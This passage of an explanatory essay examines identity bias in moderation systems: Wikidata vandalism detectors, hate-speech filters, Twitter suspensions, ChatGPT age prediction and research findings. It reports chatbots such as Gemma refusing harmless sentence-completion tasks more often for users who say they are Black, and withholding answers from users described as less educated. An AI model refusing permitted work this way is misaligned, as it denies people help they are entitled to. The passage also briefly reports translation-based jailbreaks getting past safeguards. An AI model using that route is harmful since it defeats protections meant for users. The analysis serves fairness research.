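| Registered | 977 | 42 | 935 |

Reviewers had wrongly rolled back 82% of the harmless anonymous edits in the table and 4% of the harmless registered ones. The sample greatly exaggerates how often reviewers undo harmless edits on Wikidata as a whole, because half of it consists of rolled-back edits by design, while such edits are a tiny minority on the site.

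The odds ratio avoids this problem because including too many rolled-back edits raises the odds for both groups by the same factor. Among harmless edits by anonymous editors, 103 had been rolled back and 23 had not. For registered editors, the counts were 42 and 935. The odds that a harmless edit had been rolled back were therefore about 100 times as high for anonymous editors. Because some of these counts are small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 170.

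Heindorf and colleagues' figures for a later sample, from May and June 2016, imply that Wikidata reviewers rolled back about 2% of harmless anonymous edits and about 0.01% of harmless registered ones. An anonymous editor's harmless link edit therefore usually survived, but it was far more likely to be rolled back than a registered editor's.

The content of the edits may explain some of this difference. "Harmless" edits range from perfect ones to clumsy ones that happen to be true, and anonymous editors may make more of the clumsy ones. They may also edit the kinds of page that vandals target. Entries about people received the most vandalism and the most harmless anonymous edits. A reviewer who judged by content alone could therefore wrongly undo more anonymous edits, although the content would have to differ greatly between anonymous and registered editors to produce an odds ratio of 100.

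Heindorf and colleagues suggested that reviewers had seen so much anonymous vandalism that they undid any anonymous edit that looked odd, but did not look closely at registered editors' work. The researchers did not suspect malice. The behavior they described would be statistical discrimination in deciding which edits to check, and perhaps inaccurate statistical discrimination in deciding which to undo.

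### What blind relabelling changed

For the 2016 sample, a reviewer judged 1,000 edits, 250 from each of four groups, without knowing who had made them or whether anyone had rolled them back.

| Group of edits | Number in the test data | Vandalism among the 250 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, rolled back | 2,061 | 231 |
| Anonymous, left alone | 10,270 | 61 |
| Registered, rolled back | 368 | 221 |
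| Registered, left alone | 547,825 | 11 |

Heindorf and colleagues then recalculated WDVD's average scores using only the edits that this reviewer had found harmless. The ratio of anonymous editors' average score to registered editors' fell from 310.7 to 143.4, and the difference fell from 0.121 to 0.083.

Much of the fall came from vandalism that the original reviewers had missed. Nearly a quarter of the anonymous edits they had left alone were vandalism, and removing those lowered the anonymous average. The registered average also rose slightly, from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. That average depends on fewer than 300 edits, most with scores near zero, so a few unusual edits could have changed the ratio substantially.

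The new labels changed only which edits counted as harmless in the comparison. WDVD had still learned from the old rollbacks, and Heindorf and colleagues had also used them to convert its scores into probabilities. The remaining ratio of 143.4 therefore mixes real differences between the groups with whatever the detector had learned from the reviewers' mistakes, so the results don't show that label bias caused half of the penalty and accurate inference the other half. Separating the two causes would require training a new detector on blind labels, and 1,000 edits are far too few for that.

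#### What the blind labels imply about base rates

Judged by rollbacks, 17% of anonymous edits and 0.07% of registered edits in the test data were vandalism, a ratio of about 250. When the four groups are scaled up to their real sizes, the blind reviewer's answers imply rates of about 36% and 4.5%, a ratio of about 8.

Wrong rollbacks explain little of this distortion. Scaled up, they come to about 160 anonymous edits and 40 registered ones, while missed vandalism comes to about 2,500 anonymous edits and 24,000 registered ones. Reviewers missed about 57% of the vandalism by anonymous editors and almost 99% of that by registered editors.

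If these estimates are right, the labels greatly understated the rate of vandalism among registered editors and did not overstate it among anonymous editors. If content evidence were equally informative for both groups, a detector making accurate inferences would multiply the odds of vandalism by about 12 when the editor was anonymous. The rollbacks in the test data imply a multiplier of about 300.

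The estimate for registered editors depends on only 11 edits and on one person's view of what counts as vandalism. An earlier check of Wikidata found vandalism in only about 1% of the edits that reviewers had left alone. But even 1% among registered editors would be about 15 times the rate in the labels.

#### Did reviewers hold anonymous editors to a stricter standard?

The same table can be used for an outcome test. Rollbacks of anonymous edits were right 92% of the time, and rollbacks of registered edits were right 88% of the time. This difference could be due to chance, so the test gives no clear sign that either group was held to a stricter standard.

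Infra-marginality makes that result hard to interpret. Anonymous editors may have produced so much blatant vandalism that rollbacks of their edits would look accurate even if reviewers held them to a stricter standard. Gaebler and Goel's more robust test would be inconclusive, because reviewers rolled back anonymous edits more often without being wrong more often.

Among the edits that reviewers left alone, about 24% of the anonymous ones were vandalism, compared with 4% of those by registered users. This suggests that reviewers were not too suspicious of anonymous editors, because they would have found more vandalism by using any extra time to check anonymous edits. The difference supports giving anonymous edits more attention, but it doesn't justify undoing harmless ones.

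This evidence does not show whether dislike of anonymous editors played a part. Heindorf and colleagues did not measure what the reviewers believed about each group.

### A detector without user features

Heindorf and colleagues built two detectors that used no information about who made an edit. FAIR-S used 14 features, such as how many people had edited the item, how common the type of link was, and whether the edit added or replaced something. FAIR-E used only which kinds of link normally go together. For instance, it could learn that an item with a citizenship and a gender is unlikely to be an "instance of" an animal, as a vandal might claim Steve Jobs is.

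The table compares them with the older detectors. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random case of vandalism above a random harmless edit, so guessing would get 0.5. When vandalism is rare, a detector can have a high ROC-AUC because it ranks most harmless edits correctly, yet still raise many false alarms. PR-AUC reflects those false alarms better.

| Detector | Ratio of average scores for harmless edits | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
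|---|---|---|---|
| WDVD | 310.7 | 0.547 | 0.990 |
| ORES | 133.1 | 0.434 | 0.965 |
| Wikidata's hand-written filter rules | 69.2 | 0.302 | 0.924 |
| FAIR-S | 11.9 | 0.316 | 0.963 |
| WDVD with anonymous scores reduced | 11.8 | 0.340 | 0.976 |
| FAIR-E | 5.6 | 0.177 | 0.865 |

FAIR-S cut the ratio from 310.7 to 11.9, but its PR-AUC was 0.316, well below WDVD's 0.547. Overall, it ranked edits almost as well as ORES did, but it was worse at picking out the most certain vandalism, the task that matters most for a bot that reverts edits automatically.

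Heindorf and colleagues got a similar result without building a new model, by using a formula to reduce WDVD's scores for anonymous editors. This gave slightly better accuracy at almost the same ratio. They still saw an advantage in FAIR-S, because it makes a site's decisions easier to explain to the people whose edits it reverts.

These accuracy figures probably overstate what a site loses by ignoring who made the edit, because they all measure agreement with past rollbacks. If reviewers missed a registered editor's vandalism, a detector that caught it would be marked wrong for raising a false alarm, while one that passed the edit because its author was registered would be marked correct.

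The remaining ratio of 11.9 shows that harmless anonymous edits differ from harmless registered ones in ways that FAIR-S could detect. Some of those differences may be real signs of risk. But because FAIR-S learned from the same rollbacks, others may have become warning signs only because reviewers were harsher on anonymous editors.

A model can recover much of the effect of location from other features. WDVD, which used location, gave harmless anonymous edits from Mexico vandalism scores 3.1 times as high as those of other harmless anonymous edits. FAIR-S did not use location, but its scores for the edits from Mexico were still 2.8 times as high. Both models scored edits from Japan lower than others.

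### Newer detectors

Since 2019, better language models have made it easier to judge the content of an edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their 2023 Wikipedia system on a week of edits in 47 languages. About 24% of the anonymous edits had been reverted, 7.93 times the rate for registered editors. The researchers compared that ratio with how much more often each model flagged anonymous edits than registered editors' edits.

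| Wikipedia model | ROC-AUC, all edits | ROC-AUC, anonymous edits only | Flag rate, anonymous ÷ registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.84 | 0.70 | 20.02 |
| New model without user features | 0.84 | 0.78 | 3.08 |
| New model with user features | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9.54 |
| New model trained only on anonymous edits | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2.06 |

Without information about the editor, the new model matched ORES across all edits and was much better at telling good anonymous edits from bad ones. Adding user features made it more accurate overall but hardly helped within the anonymous group. These features mainly separated anonymous editors from registered ones. Whether the editor was anonymous was the most influential of the model's 137 features, and flagging every anonymous edit would have given a ROC-AUC of 0.75.

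Trokhymovych and colleagues treated 7.93 as the fair benchmark, so they judged ORES heavily biased and the new model with user features slightly biased. But flag rates can differ by more than base rates even when every score is accurate. A model that used only the editor's registration status would score anonymous edits at 0.24 and registered ones at 0.03. With a threshold of 0.1, it would flag every anonymous edit and no registered ones.

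A ratio below 7.93 is also ambiguous. The model without user features may have missed real problems in anonymous edits, or it may have not flagged edits that were reverted more because of who made them than what they changed. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it consists of other editors' decisions, and Trokhymovych and colleagues did not have those edits judged again.

An editor found an extreme case of the same pattern on the Romanian Wikipedia. ORES had marked 463 of 5,000 recent changes as likely damaging, and only 10 of the 463 came from logged-in users, according to *Disproportionate number of anonymous users in likely damaging results on rowiki* on Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's developers track their work.

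#### The 2025 Wikidata model

The newer Wikidata system works like the Wikipedia one, but it first turns every change, including changes to links between items, into text so that a language model can score it. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained and tested it on 4.8 million edits from September 2021 to September 2023, and compared it with ORES and versions of the system that used only some of the information. The "metadata" in the table includes the editor's account age and user groups.

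| Wikidata model | ROC-AUC | Edits patrollers could skip and still catch 99% of vandalism | Flag rate, anonymous ÷ registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.859 | 45% | 5.69 |
| Metadata only | 0.880 | 55% | 4.09 |
| Content only | 0.876 | 60% | 2.07 |
| Content and metadata | 0.924 | 71% | 4.43 |

In 2017, ORES was almost useless on Wikidata without its user features. By 2025, a content-only model was about as accurate as a metadata-only model, and it flagged the two groups at much closer rates. A model that used both content and metadata was more accurate than either, but it raised the ratio between the groups' flag rates from 2.07 to 4.43.

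ORES's figures of 133.1 in 2019 and 5.69 in 2025 measure different things, so the drop does not mean that it became fairer. The 2019 figure compares average scores for harmless edits, while the 2025 figure compares how often the model flagged edits of any kind, including vandalism. A perfect detector would give every harmless edit a score of zero, but its flag rates would still differ between groups by as much as their true vandalism rates do. The 2025 ratios are not adjusted for those rates, so a ratio of 2.07 isn't necessarily fairer than one of 4.43.

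The labels again came from other editors' reverts. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed edit-war reverts and self-reverts, which together made up 57.7% of the total. They also asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits, and dropped those the editor was unsure about. On the remaining 755, the combined model had a ROC-AUC of 0.932 and ORES 0.885. This supports the claim that the new model is better, but the paper does not mention hiding the editors' identities from the reviewer, so it is weaker evidence about bias than the blind review in 2019.

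Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledged that the content-only model did best on their fairness measures, but they chose the combined model because it was more accurate and could still score edits with missing content features.

### What Wikimedia runs in 2026

The combined model went into service in November 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies data to large commercial users, had requested it. In July 2026, developers began publishing the model's scores for new Wikidata edits as a public stream, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*.

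Wikidata's patrolling tools may not all use the new model. When the foundation began retiring the ORES service, developers planned to keep its old Wikidata models running until the replacement was ready, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Move Wikidata tools to Lift Wing*. Each tool then has to switch separately.

The model in service still uses the age of the account, the editor's user groups and whether the editor is anonymous. According to notes from its deployment, anonymous editors have no account age, so the developers enter −999 instead, and they use similar placeholders for user groups and for whether the editor is a bot. If the developers deleted only the anonymity feature, the model could still identify anonymous editors by the −999.

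Anonymous editing changed at about the same time. Wikimedia's sites used to display the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in, but they now show a temporary account name such as "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, 2025). The change reached Wikidata on 12 November 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Temporary accounts to Spanish, Commons, Wikidata and others* (2025). Administrators and some other users can still see the IP addresses, but most people can't, so an outside detector could no longer look up an editor's city as WDVD did.

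Temporary accounts do not seem to have changed who edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before and after the accounts were introduced on Wikidata and three other large sites, and checked the same dates in earlier years. It found no significant change in new registrations or in the share of edits by people who weren't logged in.

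Temporary accounts don't make review blind either. The account name hides where an editor is connecting from, but its format shows any reviewer that the editor isn't registered. The Wikimedia Foundation also decided that its revert-risk models should, for now, treat temporary accounts like unregistered users.

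## Do hate-speech filters and chatbot safeguards also lean on identity?

Many do, but for different reasons. Hate-speech filters respond to dialect and to words that name a group, and some chatbots' refusals depend on what users say about themselves. The accounts that Twitter suspended tended to be new. Biased labels explain part of the dialect penalty, and real differences in behaviour probably explain much of the pattern on Twitter. The cause of the chatbot refusals is unclear. None of these cases has a check as good as the blind review of Wikidata edits, so the explanations are less certain.

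### Dialect and biased labels

The best-known case concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in the dialect or by someone who identified as African American, according to a review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

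That gap alone does not show bias, because the models scored different tweets, and one set might have contained more insults. The same problem affects another 2019 study that the review describes. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in Standard American English.

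Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told some annotators, the people who label training data, which dialect a tweet was probably in. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. The words had not changed, so the difference came from the annotators' judgement.

The information may have helped annotators recognise friendly phrases they would otherwise have taken for insults. If so, the usual labels are biased against the dialect's speakers. But some annotators may have excused offensive tweets because they worried about seeming prejudiced. Judgements from people who speak the dialect could help settle which labels were right.

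The experiment also shows a limit of blind relabelling. Dialect can change what words mean, so reviewers who don't know the dialect may make more mistakes. Hiding an editor's registration status from Wikidata reviewers removes little useful information, because the status doesn't change what an edit means.

Unfamiliarity with the dialect is probably not the only reason annotators rate African American English as toxic. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Misunderstanding the dialect would not obviously explain the lower ratings for anti-Black language, so the finding points to dislike of Black people or false beliefs about them, although it does not separate the two.

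Replacing human annotators with language models may not remove the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on matched texts in the two dialects and found racial stereotypes in their annotations.

#### Reward models

Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, which score possible answers so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. A reward model that favours one dialect could pass that preference on to the chatbot. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences less well on African American English, with accuracy about 4% lower on average. The models often preferred the mainstream English version of a text and steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American English.

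Newer results are less consistent. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten gave different average scores to the two versions, but the direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher for Standard American English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

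Training labels that are consistently biased against the dialect should push the scores in the same direction each time. Yang's results therefore show a disparity of unknown cause. They are also only indirect evidence about moderation, because a reward model is trained to score the quality of answers, not to detect posts that break rules.

### Words that name a group

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate speech. They also missed hateful posts that used coded language instead of naming a group. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.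 The model dates the researchers could find were from 2023, so current versions may behave differently.

People often write about their own lives, so a word like "gay" is indirect evidence of who wrote a post. A filter that penalises the word will therefore remove more harmless posts by gay people than by others.

The way researchers collect training data can produce this penalty even when every label is correct. Suppose 5% of a site's posts containing the word "gay" are abusive. Researchers who need examples of abuse search for them, so 50% of the posts with that word in their dataset are abusive. A classifier trained on the dataset will start from 1:1 odds that such a post is abusive, when the true odds are 1:19. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, caused by a false base rate in the sample.

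Hartmann and colleagues mention an extreme case of uneven sampling, a well-known hate-speech dataset in which one person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist tweets. A classifier trained on this dataset could score well partly by recognising that person's writing style.

Slurs that a group has reclaimed cause similar mistakes. Röttger and colleagues tested four models in 2021 with HateCheck, a set of short test posts. Sabadin and colleagues report that the models correctly labeled only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts with reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless posts with ordinary swearing. The training data probably contained many friendly uses of swear words but few of slurs. If so, the cause is again a training sample that misrepresents how people use a word.

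### New accounts on Twitter

Account age is a more direct identity proxy. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) studied how Twitter, now X, handled tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Native speakers of eight languages labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets, and the researchers checked five months later which tweets and accounts were still online.

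About 20% of the hateful tweets were gone, compared with 56% of the scams. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the other users. For every kind of tweet in the study, the suspended accounts were newer than the rest.

| Content of the user's sampled tweet | Median account age in days, suspended | Median account age in days, not suspended |
|---|---|---|
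| Scam or adult content | 279 | 417 |
| Hateful | 221 | 874 |
| Neutral | 112 | 1,035 |

In the neutral group, suspended users had a median of 21 followers and had posted 116 other tweets that day, compared with 401 followers and 15 other tweets for users who kept their accounts. On average, 23% of the suspended users' other tweets were scams, compared with 0.2% for the rest. Many of the suspended users were apparently spammers whose one sampled tweet happened to be harmless, which helps explain the pattern.

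This looks mainly like a difference in base rates, since new accounts with few followers probably did post more scams. But the percentages are rough, because the researchers found the other scams with software that searches for certain words and patterns. Scammers may also have new accounts because Twitter keeps suspending their old ones, in which case account age partly reflects earlier enforcement. The study also did not measure how often Twitter suspended honest newcomers by mistake, so it cannot show whether Twitter treated newcomers more harshly than their behaviour justified.

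#### Why a suspension is a poor label for a post

Suppose a developer wants to train a hate-speech classifier on these tweets but has no labels, so they count a tweet as hateful if Twitter later suspended its author. This method misses 91.6% of the users who posted hate and wrongly flags 8.2% of those who did not.

With those error rates, the label-bias formula scores a plainly harmless tweet at 8.2% and a plainly hateful one at 8.4%. The labels are almost unrelated to whether a tweet is hateful but closely related to the account that posted it, so a classifier that had account age as a feature would learn to give new accounts high scores.

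Suspensions would work better as labels for scams, because Twitter suspended scammers much more often. But using suspensions labels every post from an account the same way, so a scammer's "good morning" gets the same label as the scam. The classifier could then penalise an honest newcomer's "good morning" too.

Tonneau and colleagues defend using suspensions to measure enforcement. They found that, among users with similar accounts and similar other tweets, the odds of suspension were 4.6 times as high when the sampled tweet was a scam or adult content as when it was neutral, and 1.7 times as high when it was hateful. Suspensions therefore reflect what people post, which supports using them to study how a platform treats accounts, but not to decide whether a particular tweet broke a rule.

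#### Whom do users suspect?

Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, found that regulars on Twitter were quicker to suspect each other of being bots than to suspect newcomers. The study covers more than a million checks that people made between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a public tool that estimated whether a Twitter account was automated.

The median account that people checked was 1,418 days old, compared with 728 days for a background sample of active accounts. Only 4.4% of the checked accounts were 30 days old or younger, about half the background rate of 9.2%. Checked accounts also had more followers, so people may have checked them because they were more noticeable. Checking an account is also different from reporting it to moderators, and users may react differently to spam or rudeness. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that user reports always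 affect newcomers most.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT also uses account age to judge whether a user is a child. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), OpenAI announced that a model would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The model's inputs include how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of the user's conversations.

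If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits material such as gore, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or violent role play. The limits apply to the whole account, so a novelist whom the model takes for a teenager may get a tamer murder scene than another novelist who makes the same request.

This is statistical discrimination by design, because OpenAI can't observe most users' ages. When it is unsure of a user's age or has incomplete information, it applies the limits, so it wrongly restricts more adults in order to miss fewer children. Adults who have just joined may be more likely to get the limits, because a new account has little history. OpenAI does not say how much weight it gives to account age.

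Neither page gives an error rate, though the help page says age prediction is "not perfect". If most users are adults, even a fairly accurate model could restrict more adults than children, just as the photography forum's filter removed more honest posts than advertisements.

Adults can remove the limits by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document. Like appeals, these checks reveal mistakes only about people who request them, and a 15-year-old whom the model misclassifies as an adult has no reason to request one.

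### Do chatbots refuse some users more than others?

A chatbot may also respond to an identity the user states. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, describe an earlier study in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately, and withheld information more often, when the biography suggested weak English, little education or an origin outside the United States. The questions tested science and common misconceptions, so refusing to answer them was unlikely to prevent any harm.

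Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They asked each model to finish about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some instructions began with a biography such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but were written in African American English, Singaporean English or Standard American English.

Qwen never refused. Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when users claimed to be Black than when they claimed to be White. Almost 98% of Gemma's refusals were "soft", meaning it avoided the task without citing a policy, for example by asking for the full prompt.

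| Instruction to Gemma | Soft refusals, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Biography says the user is Black | 630 |
| Biography says the user is White or Singaporean (average of the two) | 424 |
| African American English, no biography | 116 |
| Standard American English, no biography | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 16 |

The sentences were the same in every condition, so changing the stated identity caused the difference between Black and White users. It's hard to see how someone's race could help predict whether finishing a sentence from Wikipedia would do harm, so accurate inference is an unlikely explanation. But the result does not show that a safety rule was responsible either, so the cause remains unknown. The prompts were unfinished sentences, and Gemma may often have asked for the rest of the sentence because the biography made the task confusing. Haq and Saldías also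 used only one wording for each identity, and another wording might have produced a different gap.

Refusals fell sharply when Haq and Saldías replaced the biography with dialect, and they concluded that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. For African American English, the table supports a simpler explanation, that most of the fall came from leaving out the biography. Without a biography, refusals were slightly more common in that dialect than in Standard American English. Only Singaporean English had clearly fewer refusals than the standard version.

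### When the evidence is weaker for some groups

A filter can also treat groups differently because it is worse at judging some kinds of text. Tonneau and colleagues compared hate-speech detectors on Twitter posts by average precision, which is essentially the PR-AUC measure from the Wikidata studies. The best detector scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish.

The detector itself was probably worse at Turkish. Average precision tends to be lower when violations are rare, but rarity does not explain the Turkish result, since hate speech made up 0.50% of the Turkish tweets and 0.60% of the French ones. Unclear labels are not an obvious explanation either, because the Turkish annotators agreed with each other more than the French ones did. Perspective, a Google service, was the best detector in all eight languages. It will close on 31 December 2026, according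 to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

When a filter has only weak evidence that a text is harmful, it often lets the text through. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter from Meta, wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the safe texts in a Taiwanese test set but missed 43.6% of the unsafe ones. Many of the missed texts used local slang or hid an insult inside a question. Taiwanese users of such a filter would lose few harmless posts but see a lot of abuse, like the speakers of the unreadable dialect on a site with a high removal threshold.

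Chatbot safeguards can fail in the same way. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. Sabadin and colleagues report that this raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using harmful posts and harmless posts that looked similar. They measured how well each system told the two apart and compared that with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but were still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet.

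The researchers warn that a system can appear to treat a language fairly just because it flags very little content in that language. An audit that counts only false positives will miss this, since a filter that never flags Arabic posts never wrongly removes one.

Models also get weaker evidence from text in African American English. All nine language models that Yang tested were worse at predicting text in the dialect. On average, they gave the next piece of text about 1.75 times as much probability in the Standard American English version as in the dialect version. This may be partly because their training data contains so little of the dialect. Haq and Saldías cite Deas and colleagues' finding that it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed it. A filter with biased labels can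 therefore leave later models with less of the dialect to learn from, which makes their judgements of it noisier.

#### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text could similarly disadvantage some groups of writers. Suppose a detector treats predictable wording as a sign that a language model wrote an essay. People writing in a second language may rely more on common words and set phrases, so the detector could mistake their work for a model's. The same detector might be less likely to flag text in African American English, because language models predict it less accurately.

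Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of essays by native speakers and 10% of essays by second-language writers. In a college where each group hands in 100 essays and nobody has used AI, it will flag one essay by a native speaker and ten by second-language writers. The gap arises because predictable wording is weaker evidence of AI use when the writer is working in a second language. It can arise even if, as here, the base rate of AI use is zero in both groups and every label in the detector's training data is correct.

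A detector given the writer's first language as a feature could learn to require stronger evidence before flagging a second-language writer, so using a fact about the writer would reduce the penalty.

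## Should identity features be removed, and what happens when they are?

Removing account age from a filter stops the filter from using it directly. Whether this is fairer depends partly on whether accurate inferences about groups are objectionable, and the effect on accuracy depends on why the filter penalised newcomers.

### Is an accurate inference unfair?

*Profiling vandalism in Wikipedia* (de Laat, 2016) draws on Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law who defended decisions based on general rules. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, catches some safe drivers and misses some unsafe ones. Schauer accepted that such rules are less fair than judging every case in full, but he thought they could still be worth having because they are predictable, save effort and prevent some of the mistakes officials make when left to their own judgement.

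De Laat argues that fairness is hardly at stake when patrollers are only choosing which edits to check. At the time, people made about 90,000 edits a day to the English Wikipedia, and about 8.5% were vandalism. Patrollers could not check them all, and checking a random sample would have found less vandalism than using a profile without being any fairer. Users of STiki, a tool that ranks edits by estimated risk, found vandalism in 15% to 25% of the edits it showed them, although a bot had already reverted the most obvious cases. This defence is much weaker for the bot, because it reverts edits that nobody has looked at.

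De Laat complains that the patrolling tools encourage "overuse" of certain facts. Huggle, another tool, ranked edits by a score that already included anonymity, and also marked anonymous edits in grey, so a patroller could count anonymity twice. On the photography forum, a new account's post with a recommendation and a link has a 69% chance of being an advertisement. That figure already includes the account's age, which multiplied the odds by 11. A moderator who notices that the account is new and multiplies the odds by 11 again will put the chance at 96% and remove the post.

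The remedy for double counting is to hide the editor's status from patrollers and leave it in the algorithm. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) offers some support for relying on scores in this way. It studied a tool on 23 Wikipedias that flags edits when their ORES scores pass certain thresholds. Flagging led patrollers to revert more edits, especially those by established editors, whose bad edits patrollers may have been overlooking. The effect varied with the sign of inexperience considered.

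De Laat wants to go further with anonymity and remove it as a feature from the algorithms too. Wikipedia invites people to edit without registering, and some have good reasons to, such as involvement in a political conflict. He thinks Wikipedia shouldn't promise them equal standing and then watch them more closely. He guessed that the loss of accuracy would be small because the algorithms had many other features. The Wikidata detectors that used no information about the editor lost more accuracy than his guess suggests.

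A stricter view is that only content should count, since the rules are about what people post. De Laat accepts this when a patroller inspects an edit, but not when an algorithm chooses which edits to inspect. For that choice, he considers an editor's newness, past warnings and poor reputation reasonable warning signs. But content sometimes doesn't show whether a post is an advertisement, as with the tripod post. A site that ignores everything else must then either leave up more advertisements or remove more honest posts.

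People's objections to using group traits also seem to depend on the consequences. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers asked members of the public, lawyers and computer scientists about algorithms that predict whether defendants are dangerous. Most disliked the use of race or gender, but support rose substantially after they read that ignoring these traits could lead to more Black or female defendants being held in jail. The paper also describes an earlier survey of 100 people, in which 21% thought using race was fair and 42% thought so if it made the predictions more accurate.

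#### Is newness different?

Newness is easier to defend than race as a basis for profiling because people outgrow it and, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out, it is not a legally protected trait. De Laat cites an argument by Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser that profiling does extra harm to people who already face discrimination, because each search reminds them of it. This argument applies less to newcomers, since few people have suffered elsewhere for having a new account.

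But being new to a site may correlate with traits that the law protects. When a site spreads to another country, many of its new accounts will belong to people from that country. Recent immigrants and young people may also be more common among newcomers. If so, a penalty on new accounts falls more heavily on those groups for as long as they keep joining, even though each member eventually outgrows it. Members also have to stay long enough to outgrow it, and they may leave if the filter removes too many of their posts. Using dialect as a feature is harder to defend, because people don't outgrow their dialect and it is often closely tied to race or nationality.

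### What does the law allow?

Accuracy is usually no defence for using race or sex directly. US employment law forbids hiring decisions based on generalisations about race or sex, even true ones (Agan and Starr, 2016, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*). In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not base its pension scheme on the prediction that women live longer. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice similarly stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums.

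Both legal systems are more permissive about proxies. A neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the organisation using it can show that it needs the rule. This is called disparate impact in US law and indirect discrimination in EU law. In April 2025 a US executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies, but it did not repeal the statutes. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap how strongly a variable may stand in for a protected trait.

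Using a protected trait to correct a model is less settled. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical college whose applicants need letters from their teachers. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students, those students will get better college grades than their letters suggest. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect this and raise its predictions for them. The paper calls the legality of doing so "not entirely clear". The argument for it has since become harder to make in the US, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. Nyarko and colleagues had cited affirmative action in universities as the most relevant example of a race-conscious practice that courts allowed.

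The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit, but not ordinary content moderation. US discrimination statutes also mainly cover areas such as jobs, housing and lending. A forum's treatment of newcomers would therefore rarely raise a legal question, except perhaps when account age closely tracked a protected trait.

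### When removal makes a classifier more accurate

Suppose the penalty comes entirely from biased labels. In an earlier example, newcomers and old members broke the rule equally often, but moderators wrongly removed 20% of newcomers' innocent posts and 2% of old members'. A classifier that knows account age gives a newcomer's plainly innocent post a score of 20%, the same score it gives an old member's post with an 18% chance of breaking the rule.

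Removing account age, along with everything that reveals it, gives each post the average of the scores it would have received from the two groups, provided both groups write equal numbers of each kind of post. A plainly innocent post then scores 11%, a post with an even chance of breaking the rule scores 55.5%, and a certain violation scores 100%. Most of these scores are still too high, but they now rank posts correctly regardless of who wrote them.

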